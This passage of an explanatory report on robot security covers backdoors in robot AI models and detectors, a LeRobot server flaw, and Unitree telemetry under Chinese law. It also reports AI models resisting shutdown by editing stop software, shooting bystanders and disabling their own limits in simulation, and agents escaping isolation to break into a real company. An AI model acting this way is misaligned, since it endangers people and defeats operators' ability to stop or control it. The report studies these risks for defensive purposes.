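Simple defences hardly help. INFUSE still had a success rate of 87.5% when the camera images were heavily compressed, 91.5% when noise was added to them, and 90.4% when a fifth of the model's modules were reset. Newer methods monitor what happens inside the model while the robot works. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) noticed that a trigger makes the model's uncertainty unusually uniform across the image. Their software raises an alarm when it detects this pattern, then covers small areas of the image until the pattern disappears. It fills in the area responsible with plausible background,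 and the robot carries on. This reduced BadVLA's success rate from 100% to an average of 7.0% and hardly affected normal tasks. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) describes a method that also removes suspicious areas from the image, but finds them by looking for parts that attract abnormal attention from the model.

TrustVLA is meant for triggers that cover a small area of the image, and its developers don't promise that it will stop an attacker who knows how it works. How well it works may also depend heavily on the attack. TMT's developers compared TrustVLA with their own detector, which learns from normal runs how the model represents a scene and how that representation changes from layer to layer. They trained the detectors on three simulated tasks and tested them on seven others.

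| Attack | TMT: attacks detected | TMT: false alarms | TrustVLA: attacks detected | TrustVLA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

TMT's developers ran TrustVLA themselves, and TrustVLA's own developers might have got better results. But the difference is large, and TrustVLA should be able to handle GoBA's trigger, which is a physical box. A robot pursuing the wrong goal moves smoothly and sensibly, so a detector that looks for disrupted behaviour may miss the attack. On a real robot arm, TMT detected every GoBA attack without a false alarm, in 30 runs on each of two unfamiliar tasks. A simpler method from 2018 did equally well in this test.

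Even the better detector, TMT, has practical problems. If one run in 10,000 contains a trigger, a false alarm rate of 8.6% produces about 1,000 false alarms for every real one, and operators would soon ignore them. In the DropVLA attacks, TMT's alarm came on average almost six decisions after the trigger appeared, when the robot may already have dropped its load. The part of TMT that works best on unfamiliar tasks has to learn from an earlier attack which layers to watch. Without that part, TMT detected only 15.2% of the DropVLA attacks.

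Removing the backdoor looks much easier if the owner knows the trigger. *TMT* describes a method in which developers show a copy of the tampered model the same scene with and without the trigger, and train it to do in both cases what the original does without the trigger. The share of tasks completed with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96% for the three attacks, and normal performance fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. But this training needs scenes that contain the trigger, so it can't clean a model whose trigger nobody has found.

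### Attacks on the server that runs the model

A large model may need a more powerful computer than the robot can carry, so LeRobot can run it on a separate server. The robot sends its camera images to the server and receives movement commands in return. An attacker who controls the server can therefore direct the robot's movements without a backdoor in the model.

VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* describes a critical flaw in this connection, CVE-2026-25874, with a severity score of 9.3. The server and the robot exchange data in a format called pickle, which can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens the data. The connection has no login and no encryption. Anyone who can reach the server over the network can therefore run their own programs on it, and the software on the robot's side has the same flaw. An intruder could then send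 the robot different movements without altering the model's weights, so checking the model would not reveal the attack. As with UniBLEed, the score includes no effect on other systems, even though this server controls a robot.

A researcher known as chenpinji reported the flaw in December 2025. According to The Hacker News (2026), the LeRobot team acknowledged the risk in January and said the toolkit had so far been mainly for research and prototypes. Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck found the flaw independently and published it in April 2026, when there was still no fix. He pointed out that Hugging Face had itself created Safetensors, a safer format, because pickle is dangerous. Safetensors prevents a model file from running hidden code when someone opens it, but it can't reveal a backdoor in the weights.

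LeRobot's developers planned for version 0.6.0 to fix the flaw. That version came out on 7 July 2026, but its announcement doesn't mention a fix. On 16 July, OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), a record in an open vulnerability database, still listed only versions up to 0.5.1 as affected. This is consistent with a fix but doesn't confirm one, so users should check that the flaw is fixed before relying on the new version.

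Some users also have a reason not to update, because the new version of LeRobot drops support for the older GR00T N1.5. Hugging Face tells anyone who needs that model to stay on 0.5.1, which has the flaw. These users should run the model on the same computer as the robot's control software, if that computer is powerful enough, or keep the server on a network that no outsider can reach. NVIDIA's own GR00T software had a flaw of the same type, which let strangers run programs as root without a login. NVIDIA has issued an update, according to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025).

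## Could an AI system break into a robot or defy its operator?

An AI agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to try next. Such agents already find ways into robots when people tell them to. To take over a robot without being told to, an agent would need the ability to operate it, an inclination to misuse it and access to its controls. Misleading a robot's AI with a sign or a spoken command is a different problem, because the AI is then carrying out an outsider's plan.

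### Hacking robots on instruction

In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published the study that reported the 38 flaws in IOActive's review. They gave CAI, an AI agent for security testing, the names of three consumer robots but no technical documents. The agent looked for each robot's radio and network connections, tested them for weaknesses, and wrote programs to confirm many of the flaws it found.

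| Robot | Flaws | Main protections missing | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow, a lawnmower | 9 | A login on a maintenance service, and a separate password for each mower | Send commands to a whole fleet |
| Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton | 12 | A login on the Bluetooth link | Send commands to the motors while someone is wearing it |
| HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner | 17 | A login on the Bluetooth link, and signed updates | Switch off the suction that holds it to the glass |

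The agent gained root access to a Hookii lawnmower through its maintenance service and found a password that the company had used for its entire fleet. With this password, the agent could connect to the company's message broker, whose administrator account still had its factory password. It could then list 267 connected mowers and send commands to any of them. The researchers confirmed that they could send commands, but did not show that all 267 mowers would obey. If Hookii had given each mower its own password, restricted to that mower, and changed the administrator password, the break-in would have been limited to one machine.

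People did more of this work than the paper's claim of autonomous discovery suggests. Human operators guided the agent and intervened for safety when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud. The research team included experienced robot hackers, among them Olivier Laflamme, who later published UniBLEed. The study therefore didn't test its claim that anyone with such a tool could do the same.

The agent needed about 7 hours for all three robots, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. That is nearly five times faster, but it doesn't support the paper's statement that such work used to take months. Neither the 7-hour nor the 33-hour figure comes from a controlled measurement. A separate human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours.

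Three of the 38 flaws are less certain than the others. The researchers found two in the exoskeleton by reading its software, without a working demonstration, and saw the third, on the window cleaner's cloud platform, only once. They assigned the severity scores themselves. They chose not to request CVEs because they think the system does little to get flaws fixed, so an owner who searches the CVE list won't find any of the 38.

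Alias Robotics makes CAI and is developing a defence system for robots, so it benefits if readers believe that only AI defences can keep up with AI attacks. Most of the flaws are as basic as a missing login, so the study is weaker evidence that AI can break into well-protected robots than that poorly protected ones have become easier to hack.

In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried the reverse, together with Makris and Finisterre, who discovered UniPwn. They installed CAI on a Unitree G1 and had it look for ways to attack Unitree's cloud from inside the robot. The agent mapped the robot's connections to the company's servers, tried to log in anonymously and failed. It then prepared logins with the robot's own certificates and listed possible attacks. The researchers did not let it take the final step, for ethical reasons, so it didn't break into anything.

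That test matters most to whoever runs the network the robot uses, because a hijacked robot could carry an AI agent past the firewall. However, the G1's main computer has only 8 GB of memory, far too little to run a leading language model. The agent presumably relied on a model it reached over the internet, in which case a network that blocked the connection would have disabled the agent.

The most impressive recent hacking by AI took place on ordinary computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was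 $168. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

A test on a simulated company network can't show whether a model could attack through Bluetooth, decode a robot maker's proprietary message format or control a robot's movements. The result is still relevant to robot fleets, because companies often manage them from servers on such a network.

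### How well can a language model operate a robot?

In 2025, language models were poor at operating robots. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had them run a robot vacuum on errands such as delivering butter. Tyson reports in *Stressed-out LLM-powered robot vacuum cleaner goes into meltdown* that the best model scored 40%, compared with 95% for humans.

By November 2026, models could control much more complicated machines. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Comparing this score with the butter test score does not measure progress, because the tasks differ too much. A simulator also leaves out worn joints and slippery floors.

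Results on real hardware are similar. In September 2026, the company Robocurve had models control a pair of robot arms and gave them dangerous tasks that a safe robot should refuse. GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. The 97% in the headline seems to be GPT-6 Astra's figure alone, because Fable attempted only 80 of its 100 tasks.

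A model needs less skill to control a robot if the robot's own software handles more of the movement. For example, a model that can tell a robot dog to walk forward doesn't have to know how to balance it. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models on robots ranging from simple simulated devices to a real Unitree Go2, and varied the commands from direct motor control to higher-level instructions.

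Causing a collision takes even less skill. In an exercise at Anthropic, volunteers used Claude to write a program that made a robot dog walk at one metre per second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five metres away, and the dog headed straight for it, though nobody had meant any harm. A 61% success rate on useful tasks is therefore little reassurance about accidents or deliberate misuse.

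### The robot dog and the red button

The best-known test of whether an AI would let someone switch off its robot is Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* A language model had to patrol a room using a robot dog's camera and movement commands. A big red button in the room had a label saying it shut down the dog. Once someone pressed it, the robot was supposed to shut down at the model's next action. In 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the software responsible for it.

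Ten trials are too few to tell whether the real robot resists more or less often than the simulated one, because a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The physical trials do show that the behaviour isn't limited to simulators.

The setup also made resistance possible, because the button evidently triggered software that the model could change instead of cutting the power. A stop that acts directly on the hardware wouldn't have this weakness.

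Palisade Research also tried explicitly telling the model to allow shutdown. In the simulated trials, the model then resisted less often but still did so sometimes. Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown, and most of their evidence comes from software tests without a robot.

One explanation for a model resisting shutdown is that it was confused by two conflicting orders from its operator and followed the wrong one. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined one of Palisade Research's earlier software tests. The researchers read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted, and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they told the model clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, it stopped resisting.

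Confusion may not fully explain why models resist shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter et al. (2026) ran more than 100,000 software trials with 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The difference in wording could account for part of the disagreement, because forbidding interference doesn't specify what a model should do if it can't obey both orders.

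Schlatter et al. also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for robot makers, who would naturally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

In an essay summarised by Dnes.bg's *Защо някои ИИ отказват да бъдат спрени*, the psychologist Peter J. Marshall warns against reading a survival instinct into such behaviour. A robot vacuum returns to its charger when its battery runs low because its designers built that in. A language model may keep itself running because it can't finish a task once it is off. But Marshall notes that in the larger of two recent experiments, some resistance remained even after researchers had given shutdown priority, and he considers the reason an open question.

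The reason for the resistance matters to an operator mainly because it affects the remedy. Better instructions will be enough if ambiguous orders cause all of the resistance, but if they cause only some of it, the robot also needs a stop control that the model can't access.

A newer test found much lower rates of resistance to shutdown. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request at different points in recordings of software agents at work and observed how the agents responded. The agents could verify the request by its digital signature, so they had less reason to treat it as an attack. None of the seven models complied in every scenario, but the highest rate of resistance was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks.

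A robot's emergency stop can't require such a signature, because a bystander who sees a robot arm pressing someone against a wall must be able to stop it without proving who he is.

### Violence that nobody ordered

An AI could also obey its stop button and still misuse the robot. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) had five models control a simulated delivery robot with a gun among its tools. The models' only task was to deliver a package. On the way, the robot met a protester blocking the warehouse entrance, a man beating a worker or a vandal spraying graffiti. Each model went through each scene 30 times.

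GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued its delivery. In the beating scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

The Romanian press report *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 shot the attacker in 13 runs. In three of the graffiti runs, the model entered a staff-only room, disabled security cameras and removed limits on its own movement, although the delivery required none of this. These runs are closer to defying an operator than the shootings are, because the model weakened the controls on itself.

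Shooting a man who is beating someone with a bat is arguably defence of another person. Gemini 4 Neon called it the only morally justifiable action, although it hadn't tried all its other options. There is no such excuse for shooting the protester, who wasn't endangering anyone else. A sceptic might reply that a delivery robot with a gun is an absurd setup, and that the models responded as if it were a story, where a gun that appears is expected to be fired.

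One result counts against that reply. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.6 shot the attacker in 7 of 10 runs with the ordinary instructions, but in only 1 of 10 when the researchers told it the scene was a simulation. If it had been playing along with a story, being told this should have made little difference. The result also suggests that models may behave better when they know they are being tested, in which case safety tests would underestimate the danger. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten runs on each side. In the main experiment, the same model shot the attacker in 13 of 30 runs, well below the 7 in 10 seen here.

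The three models that never fired also need more testing. Each went through the protester and beating scenes only 60 times in total, so its true rate of shooting could still be as high as about 5%. In a large fleet, even a much lower rate could eventually lead to someone being hurt.

### Obedience to harmful orders

A robot's AI may be the last safeguard when someone gives it a malicious or careless order. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, extended Robocurve's test to find out how well models perform this role. The experiment concerns obedience, so it can't show what a model would do without orders. The researchers asked models to carry out five dangerous tasks:

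- stab a baby doll, which the order described only as the thing that wasn't the bread
- put a can of compressed air on a burner
- put a screwdriver into a toaster
- put a power bank into a pot of water
- pour bleach and ammonia into one cup

The researchers used no jailbreaks. When the researchers asked for instructions in text, the six models they later ran on real robot arms refused 72% of the time. When the same models controlled the position of the arms' grippers, they refused in only 18% of 612 trials. In 252 trials where three of the models controlled the joints directly, they refused 41% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

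Often the models didn't recognise the danger. Two of them described the doll as a bag-like object. In 174 trials in which models agreed to put the can on the burner, they never mentioned pressure, fire or explosion, although the same models named these hazards in text. Failure to identify objects can't fully explain why refusals were rare, however, because they were just as rare in simulation when the researchers gave the models a list of the objects on the table.

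In three attempts on the real robot, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the doll and stabbed it anyway. Stabbing a doll harms nobody, so this doesn't show that the model would stab a child. About half of the refusals that came before the robot moved were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. But the model had refused the same act every time it was asked in text, so a buyer can't judge a robot by how its AI answers in a chat window.

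The study used only one wording for each task and few trials for each combination of model and task. Its results for individual models are therefore less reliable than the overall drop in refusals, which appeared both in simulation and on the real arms.

### Access, and what has happened outside the laboratory

A robot's own planner is already connected to the controls, but an outside agent has to find a connection first, and AI can help with that too. In the exercise at Anthropic, the team with Claude was already driving its robot dog while the team without Claude was still trying to connect. People gave the orders in that exercise and had permission to use the robots.

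There appears to be no public case of an AI system taking over a robot without instructions. The closest real events involve software agents. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Outside investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the program grading them operated.

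OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so the hacking isn't surprising, but the agents attacked a real company outside the test. That company, Hugging Face, also publishes LeRobot, the robot toolkit described in the previous section. A similar break-in could in principle reach software that robot makers use, even if the agents weren't targeting robots.

Anthropic described less dramatic cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in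 detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Anthropic considers the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These cases are evidence only about software agents, and a model submitting a web form it should have left alone does not show that it would try to control a machine.

The lack of a robot case is only moderately reassuring, because few robots yet run on models as capable as those in these tests. An AI takeover might also look like the work of a human hacker. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. The owner of a single robot dog would probably have much more trouble identifying the intruder.

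Perez also examined how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 recorded incidents, though the percentage is approximate because two language models classified the incidents. Where a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out in cases involving physical harm or AI agents, and the legal or institutional means in other cases. Palisade Research's robot dog had a stop button, but the AI could change the software behind it.

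## What could a foreign state do with robots its companies supply?

A robot's maker already has access to it through the software and servers the maker controls. A government that can give the maker orders could use this access, so it wouldn't have to break in like a hacker. Most of the debate is about China, because the Chinese company Unitree sells affordable robots that people around the world already use.

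### Four possibilities

| What a state could do | What it needs | What is known about Unitree's robots |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | A robot that is online, and a copy of what the maker's servers receive | The G1 sends regular status reports |
| Command robots remotely | A channel that accepts orders, the keys to it, and a robot that is switched on | The Go1 robot dog had such a channel until March 2025 |
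| Alter robots by update | Control of the maker's update system, and a robot that installs the file | The G1 downloads updates over the network |
| Withhold parts or support | An order to the company | Unitree shut down a Go1 service for every customer at once |

Collecting data would be the hardest use of the robots to notice. Copying telemetry on the maker's server leaves no trace on the robot, so an agency could do it for years. Commanding a robot to hurt someone might work only once, because other customers would disconnect theirs and the maker would lose its foreign market. A state would presumably save that for a crisis. It could also send an altered update to a single customer, but an investigator could then compare the file with the one everyone else received.

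A foreign state could have its companies withhold support for their robots, which requires no hacking or secrecy. Owners would lose spare parts and security fixes, and perhaps some functions immediately. For example, the G1 EDU's Bluetooth setup relies on a Unitree server to decrypt the robot's key. If Unitree shut down that server, owners presumably couldn't use the app to move the robot to a new Wi-Fi network. A robot that doesn't need a server would keep working until something broke.

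Another state could gain most of this access by breaking into the supplier's servers, so even a buyer who trusts the supplier's government has to ask how well the supplier protects its keys.

### What the G1 reports to its maker

On 9 September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches recorded ten minutes of a G1's messages to Unitree's servers. The robot encrypts these messages, so he intercepted them inside the robot just before encryption. He found status reports of about 4.5 kilobytes, which the robot was set to send every 300 seconds. They contained:

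- the battery's charge, voltages and temperatures
- the robot's posture, and the position and temperature of its joints
- a list of its programs and whether each was running
- its use of processor, memory and storage

A robot that stays on all day and reports every five minutes would send 288 reports, or about 1.3 megabytes. Most of this is data a maker would want for diagnosing faults, such as a knee motor's temperature, which is worthless to a spy. The timing of the reports could be more useful, because it shows when the robot is working and when it is charging. For a security robot, that is roughly its patrol schedule.

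The recording doesn't show that the robot sent sound, video or maps to Unitree. The summary of Mayoral-Vilches' full report describes the telemetry as including audio and visual data, but in the shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't confirm this with their limited inspection. They observed that the microphones, camera and LiDAR feed data streams inside the robot, and that its software includes a tool for sending video to Amazon's cloud. They inferred from this that the robot could record meetings or map a building for someone abroad.

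The traffic figures are also evidence against continuous video. Mayoral-Vilches counted 187,378 bytes sent to the main server in ten minutes. That averages about 2,500 bits per second (187,378 × 8 / 600), too little for video or even an ordinary phone call. He also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second, which is about 400 times higher and enough for video, but this may be the connection's momentary speed while it was sending. The status reports account for less than a tenth of the bytes, so either the robot was sending something else as well or the counter covered more than ten minutes.

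Observing one robot for ten minutes can't rule out video that starts only on request. The robot's voice assistant could also send conversations to a different server over its own connection, which these figures don't include.

Unitree replied on 29 September that its robots are offline by default and that customers have to connect them to the internet themselves, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). A connected robot may send its serial number and "health status" to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. Unitree also said it collects no private or sensitive data without authorisation.

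Unitree's account is compatible with much of what Mayoral-Vilches found. "Health status" is a fair description of most of the captured data, but a customer who connects a robot to Wi-Fi hasn't necessarily agreed to reports every five minutes. He found no notice, no request for consent and no way to opt out. The two accounts conflict over where the data goes, because he places the servers in China's network. The robot's settings list one server for China and a default one for everywhere else, which fits Unitree's account but doesn't show where the default server is.

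Mayoral-Vilches concludes that using a G1 amounts to installing a foreign intelligence platform on one's own premises. His data don't support a claim that strong, and his company, which sells robot security, benefits from alarm. Makris and Finisterre, his co-authors on the shorter paper, don't work for the company. The study is also partly favorable to Unitree, giving the robot's security a B+, and the shorter paper calls the G1's design the most mature the team had seen in a commercial robot.

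### The remote-access service in the Go1

Makris and Finisterre had already found a more serious problem in the Go1, a robot dog that Unitree released in 2021. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a disclosure from a hacker group that issues CVEs, describes CloudSail, a remote-access service that started whenever the robot did and opened a tunnel through the owner's firewall. Anyone with a valid management key could use the tunnel to take complete control of the robot and reach other computers on the same network. The robot's documentation didn't mention the service, and owners had no chance to accept or refuse it.

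The tunnel opened once the robot detected an internet connection, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. An owner who connected the robot for another reason could therefore have opened the tunnel unknowingly. The researchers found that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

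Accounts differ on how easy the attack was. Axios calls the flaw critical and reports that anyone who found a public web interface could locate the robots and watch live video from any that were online, without logging in. AHA! gives the flaw a tentative severity score of 6.1, well below critical, because it assumes an attacker needs a key and some luck.

Makris and Finisterre told Unitree through Twitter in December 2023 that they suspected a backdoor. They published their confirmed findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed the company the next day. Unitree had therefore been warned of the suspicion 15 months earlier, but without proof. By its own account, reproduced in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company then acted quickly, changing the key on 24 March and shutting the service down on 29 March.

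Unitree called the problem a vulnerability, not a backdoor. It said that hackers had illegally obtained the key, which an outside cloud company stored and managed, that very few Go1s were online, and that later models had never used the service. The company argued that a backdoor requires concealment and intent, and that the service involved neither. It said that owners could log in with the default password and see the service's files, that the service existed only to demonstrate remote control, and that an online service agreement mentioned the risks.

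Unitree's argument that it didn't conceal the service is weak. Few people who buy a robot dog search its file system, and an agreement on a website doesn't inform a customer who has never heard of the service. The Go1 had a backdoor in the ordinary sense of a hidden way in. Unitree's argument about intent is stronger, because a backdoor can be a demonstration feature that nobody removed.

### Does Chinese law oblige companies to help?

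The legal argument starts from the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require such help, and Article 10 lets them work abroad as well as at home. Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing them, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. On this argument, an agency could demand a fleet's telemetry from Unitree, and Unitree would have to hand it over without telling its customers.

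The same law also limits the agencies. They must respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations (Article 8), they may not exceed their powers (Article 19), and anyone may report abuses (Article 27). Under Article 11, the information they are to collect concerns acts that endanger China's security and involve foreigners.

Legal writers disagree about how effective these limits are. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, argues that the law went beyond earlier legislation. The earlier laws mainly obliged people to help stop foreign spies, while this one requires them to help China's own. He points out that it doesn't define "intelligence" or distinguish obstruction from a failure to help. It gives nobody an explicit right to refuse and has no procedure for suspending an improper demand. A draft named enterprises among those who must assist. The final version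 names only "organisations", but he doubts this change will protect companies much.

Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University responded to such fears in the Financial Times, arguing that Article 7 doesn't authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) treats his article as part of an official effort to defend the law abroad. Jeremy Daum made a more independent case on the website China Law Translate in 2024. He doubts that Article 7 was meant to make people gather information, since the law's penalties are for obstruction and Article 11 suggests a narrower purpose. But he also thinks a direct request from a security agency would be hard to resist, whatever the law's wording.

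Lawyers disagreed in much the same way over the telecoms company Huawei. Its law firm, Zhong Lun, argued that the law doesn't compel "malicious activities" and doesn't apply to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. Lester Ross, a partner at the American firm WilmerHale in Beijing, told the Financial Times that this was disingenuous because it didn't address how Huawei must cooperate. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Chinese firm, said that Huawei could not refuse. Other lawyers thought refusing would be especially hard if the data was stored in China.

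Going by the intelligence law's wording, Daum seems right about what the agencies are supposed to collect, but Tanner seems right that a company could do very little about a demand that went further. The wording may not be decisive, because a government could give directions that don't depend on any article of the law. When Australia excluded suppliers such as Huawei from its 5G networks, its stated concern was "extrajudicial directions" from a foreign government, as quoted in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*.

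Beijing has repeatedly denied making such demands. In CGTN's *China denies forcing companies to collect intelligence*, foreign ministry spokesperson Geng Shuang calls the American reading of the law incorrect and one-sided. Crismundo (2019) reports in *Chinese gov't says it won't use firms to gather intelligence* that a spokesperson for the legislature promised China would never ask its companies to break the law. The foreign ministry made the most specific statement in January 2025, saying that China has never required companies to provide data "located overseas" in violation of local laws, and never will (Global Times, 2025).

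Nobody outside the Chinese government can check that promise, and it may not cover robots whose data has already reached China. The disagreement over the G1's servers matters because the promise applies to the robot's reports if they go to Singapore, but if they go to China, they are no longer overseas and the lawyers' warning about data stored in China applies instead.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can also require American companies to hand over data that they store abroad. As Tanner notes in discussing similar powers, however, American companies have challenged intelligence requests in federal court. A European hospital that chooses an American robot would therefore get a supplier that has better legal means of resisting government orders but may still have to obey them.

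Buying robots from an American company may not completely avoid the reach of Chinese law. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government body, warned that China's laws may compel Chinese citizens who work for American firms in China to help China's intelligence agencies. An American robot maker with programmers in Shenzhen would have to consider this risk.

### From "could" to "does"

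A state can spy through a supplied robot only if an agency asks the company for data or access and the company complies. The company also needs the technical means, and the robot has to be online somewhere of interest to the agency. The Go1 service shows that Unitree once had the means, and the list of universities shows that some of its robots were in such places. But neither the Go1 disclosure nor the G1 study documents a request from an agency or a state using a robot. Makris and Finisterre wrote that it didn't matter whether anyone had abused the Go1 service, because installing it without telling users was already wrong. That is a reasonable standard for judging a product, but it isn't evidence of spying.

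The lack of evidence is more reassuring for some kinds of misuse than for others. Owners would have noticed if a state had ordered robots to attack people or had disabled a whole fleet. But they would not have noticed it copying status reports in a data centre, and proof of that would probably have to come from inside the company or the agency.

It is also unclear whether Unitree meant to create a way in. Makris told Axios that he couldn't say whether the Go1 service was deliberate surveillance or "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". After finding UniPwn, he raised the question again and told IEEE Spectrum that both answers were equally bad. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, called the Go1 service intentional, but Axios quotes no evidence from him.

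Several details fit carelessness better than espionage. Unitree used another company's commercial product, left the files where any owner could find them, and relied on a key that outsiders obtained. An intelligence agency is unlikely to want a backdoor that strangers could also use. Carelessness would also explain Unitree's other flaws, such as built-in keys that outsiders could extract. However, a deliberate backdoor could be disguised as careless work, and a state that later wanted access could exploit the flaws even if nobody had planned them.

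American products have comparable flaws, such as the Vision 60's unprotected control link and SharkNinja's over-broad cloud permissions. Neither flaw is a reason to suspect a plot by Washington, and Unitree deserves the same standard of proof. But a missing login is an omission, while someone at Unitree decided to install a remote-access service and start it automatically. That decision needs an explanation, and Unitree's explanation that the service was a demonstration feature is plausible.

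Whether a supplier's security flaws are deliberate hardly matters to a network administrator, who needs to isolate the robot either way, but it matters much more to a government. A careless supplier can improve, and Unitree's later behaviour, including the bounty it paid for UniBLEed, suggests some improvement. But if a supplier acts on a state's orders, fixing the published flaws won't help, because its next update could add new ones.

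### The American case and its critics

The strongest American argument against Unitree's robots is that they stay in use for years and the company can change them at any time. This argument doesn't depend on proof that Unitree has spied. If relations between the US and China collapsed, the US would have to trust that nobody in Beijing would use that access, and the robots would already be in place by the time evidence of misuse appeared. CNA, an American research organisation, reads Chinese law as requiring companies to assist state-directed intelligence work. According to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, the Pentagon linked Unitree to Chinese military technology in June 2026. In July the company was added to the Covered List, which bars communications equipment from receiving new authorisation for sale in the US on security grounds.

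This is a sound reason to keep such robots out of an army base but a less convincing one to keep them out of a school, because it applies equally to almost any connected device from China and doesn't show how large the risk is. Humanoid Guide reports that universities, research institutions and individual developers bought 74% of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025. Some of these buyers do research worth stealing, but few work in places where a hijacked robot could do strategic damage.

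China's government sees economic motives in American accusations against its technology companies. In Xinhua's *China refutes U.S. allegations aimed at Chinese tech firms* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian rejects them as fabrications and accuses US officials of "blatant tech-bullying and unilateral coercion". He was responding to a dispute about technology companies in general, but the charge could easily apply to robots. The G1's base price is about $13,500, and American competitors would benefit if it disappeared from their market. The security risk can still be real, and a government could answer the charge by publishing technical criteria and applying them to robots from every country. Any such criteria would also raise questions about the Vision 60.

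## Where do public institutions use robots, and what do they overlook?

Public institutions use robots mainly to keep people out of danger and to save staff time. Police send them towards armed suspects, nuclear sites use them in radioactive areas, and hospitals use them to carry medicines. Audits and purchase records suggest that institutions examine a robot's price, purpose and public image much more closely than who can connect to it, who installs its updates and what happens to its data.

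### Deployments

According to Boston Dynamics figures reported in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025), more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (armed tactical units) in the US and Canada use the company's robot dog, Spot. About 2,000 Spots are in use worldwide, most of them in industry. Italy's national police and the Dutch defence ministry also have Spots. Police fleets are small, with three Spots in Houston and two at the Massachusetts State Police.

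The Vision 60, whose control link is unprotected, is used mainly by armed forces and federal agencies. There were no reports of state or local police using it, according to *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, a guide for police buyers from CJTTEC, a US centre that tests criminal justice technology. The guide mentions use in prisons only as a future possibility.

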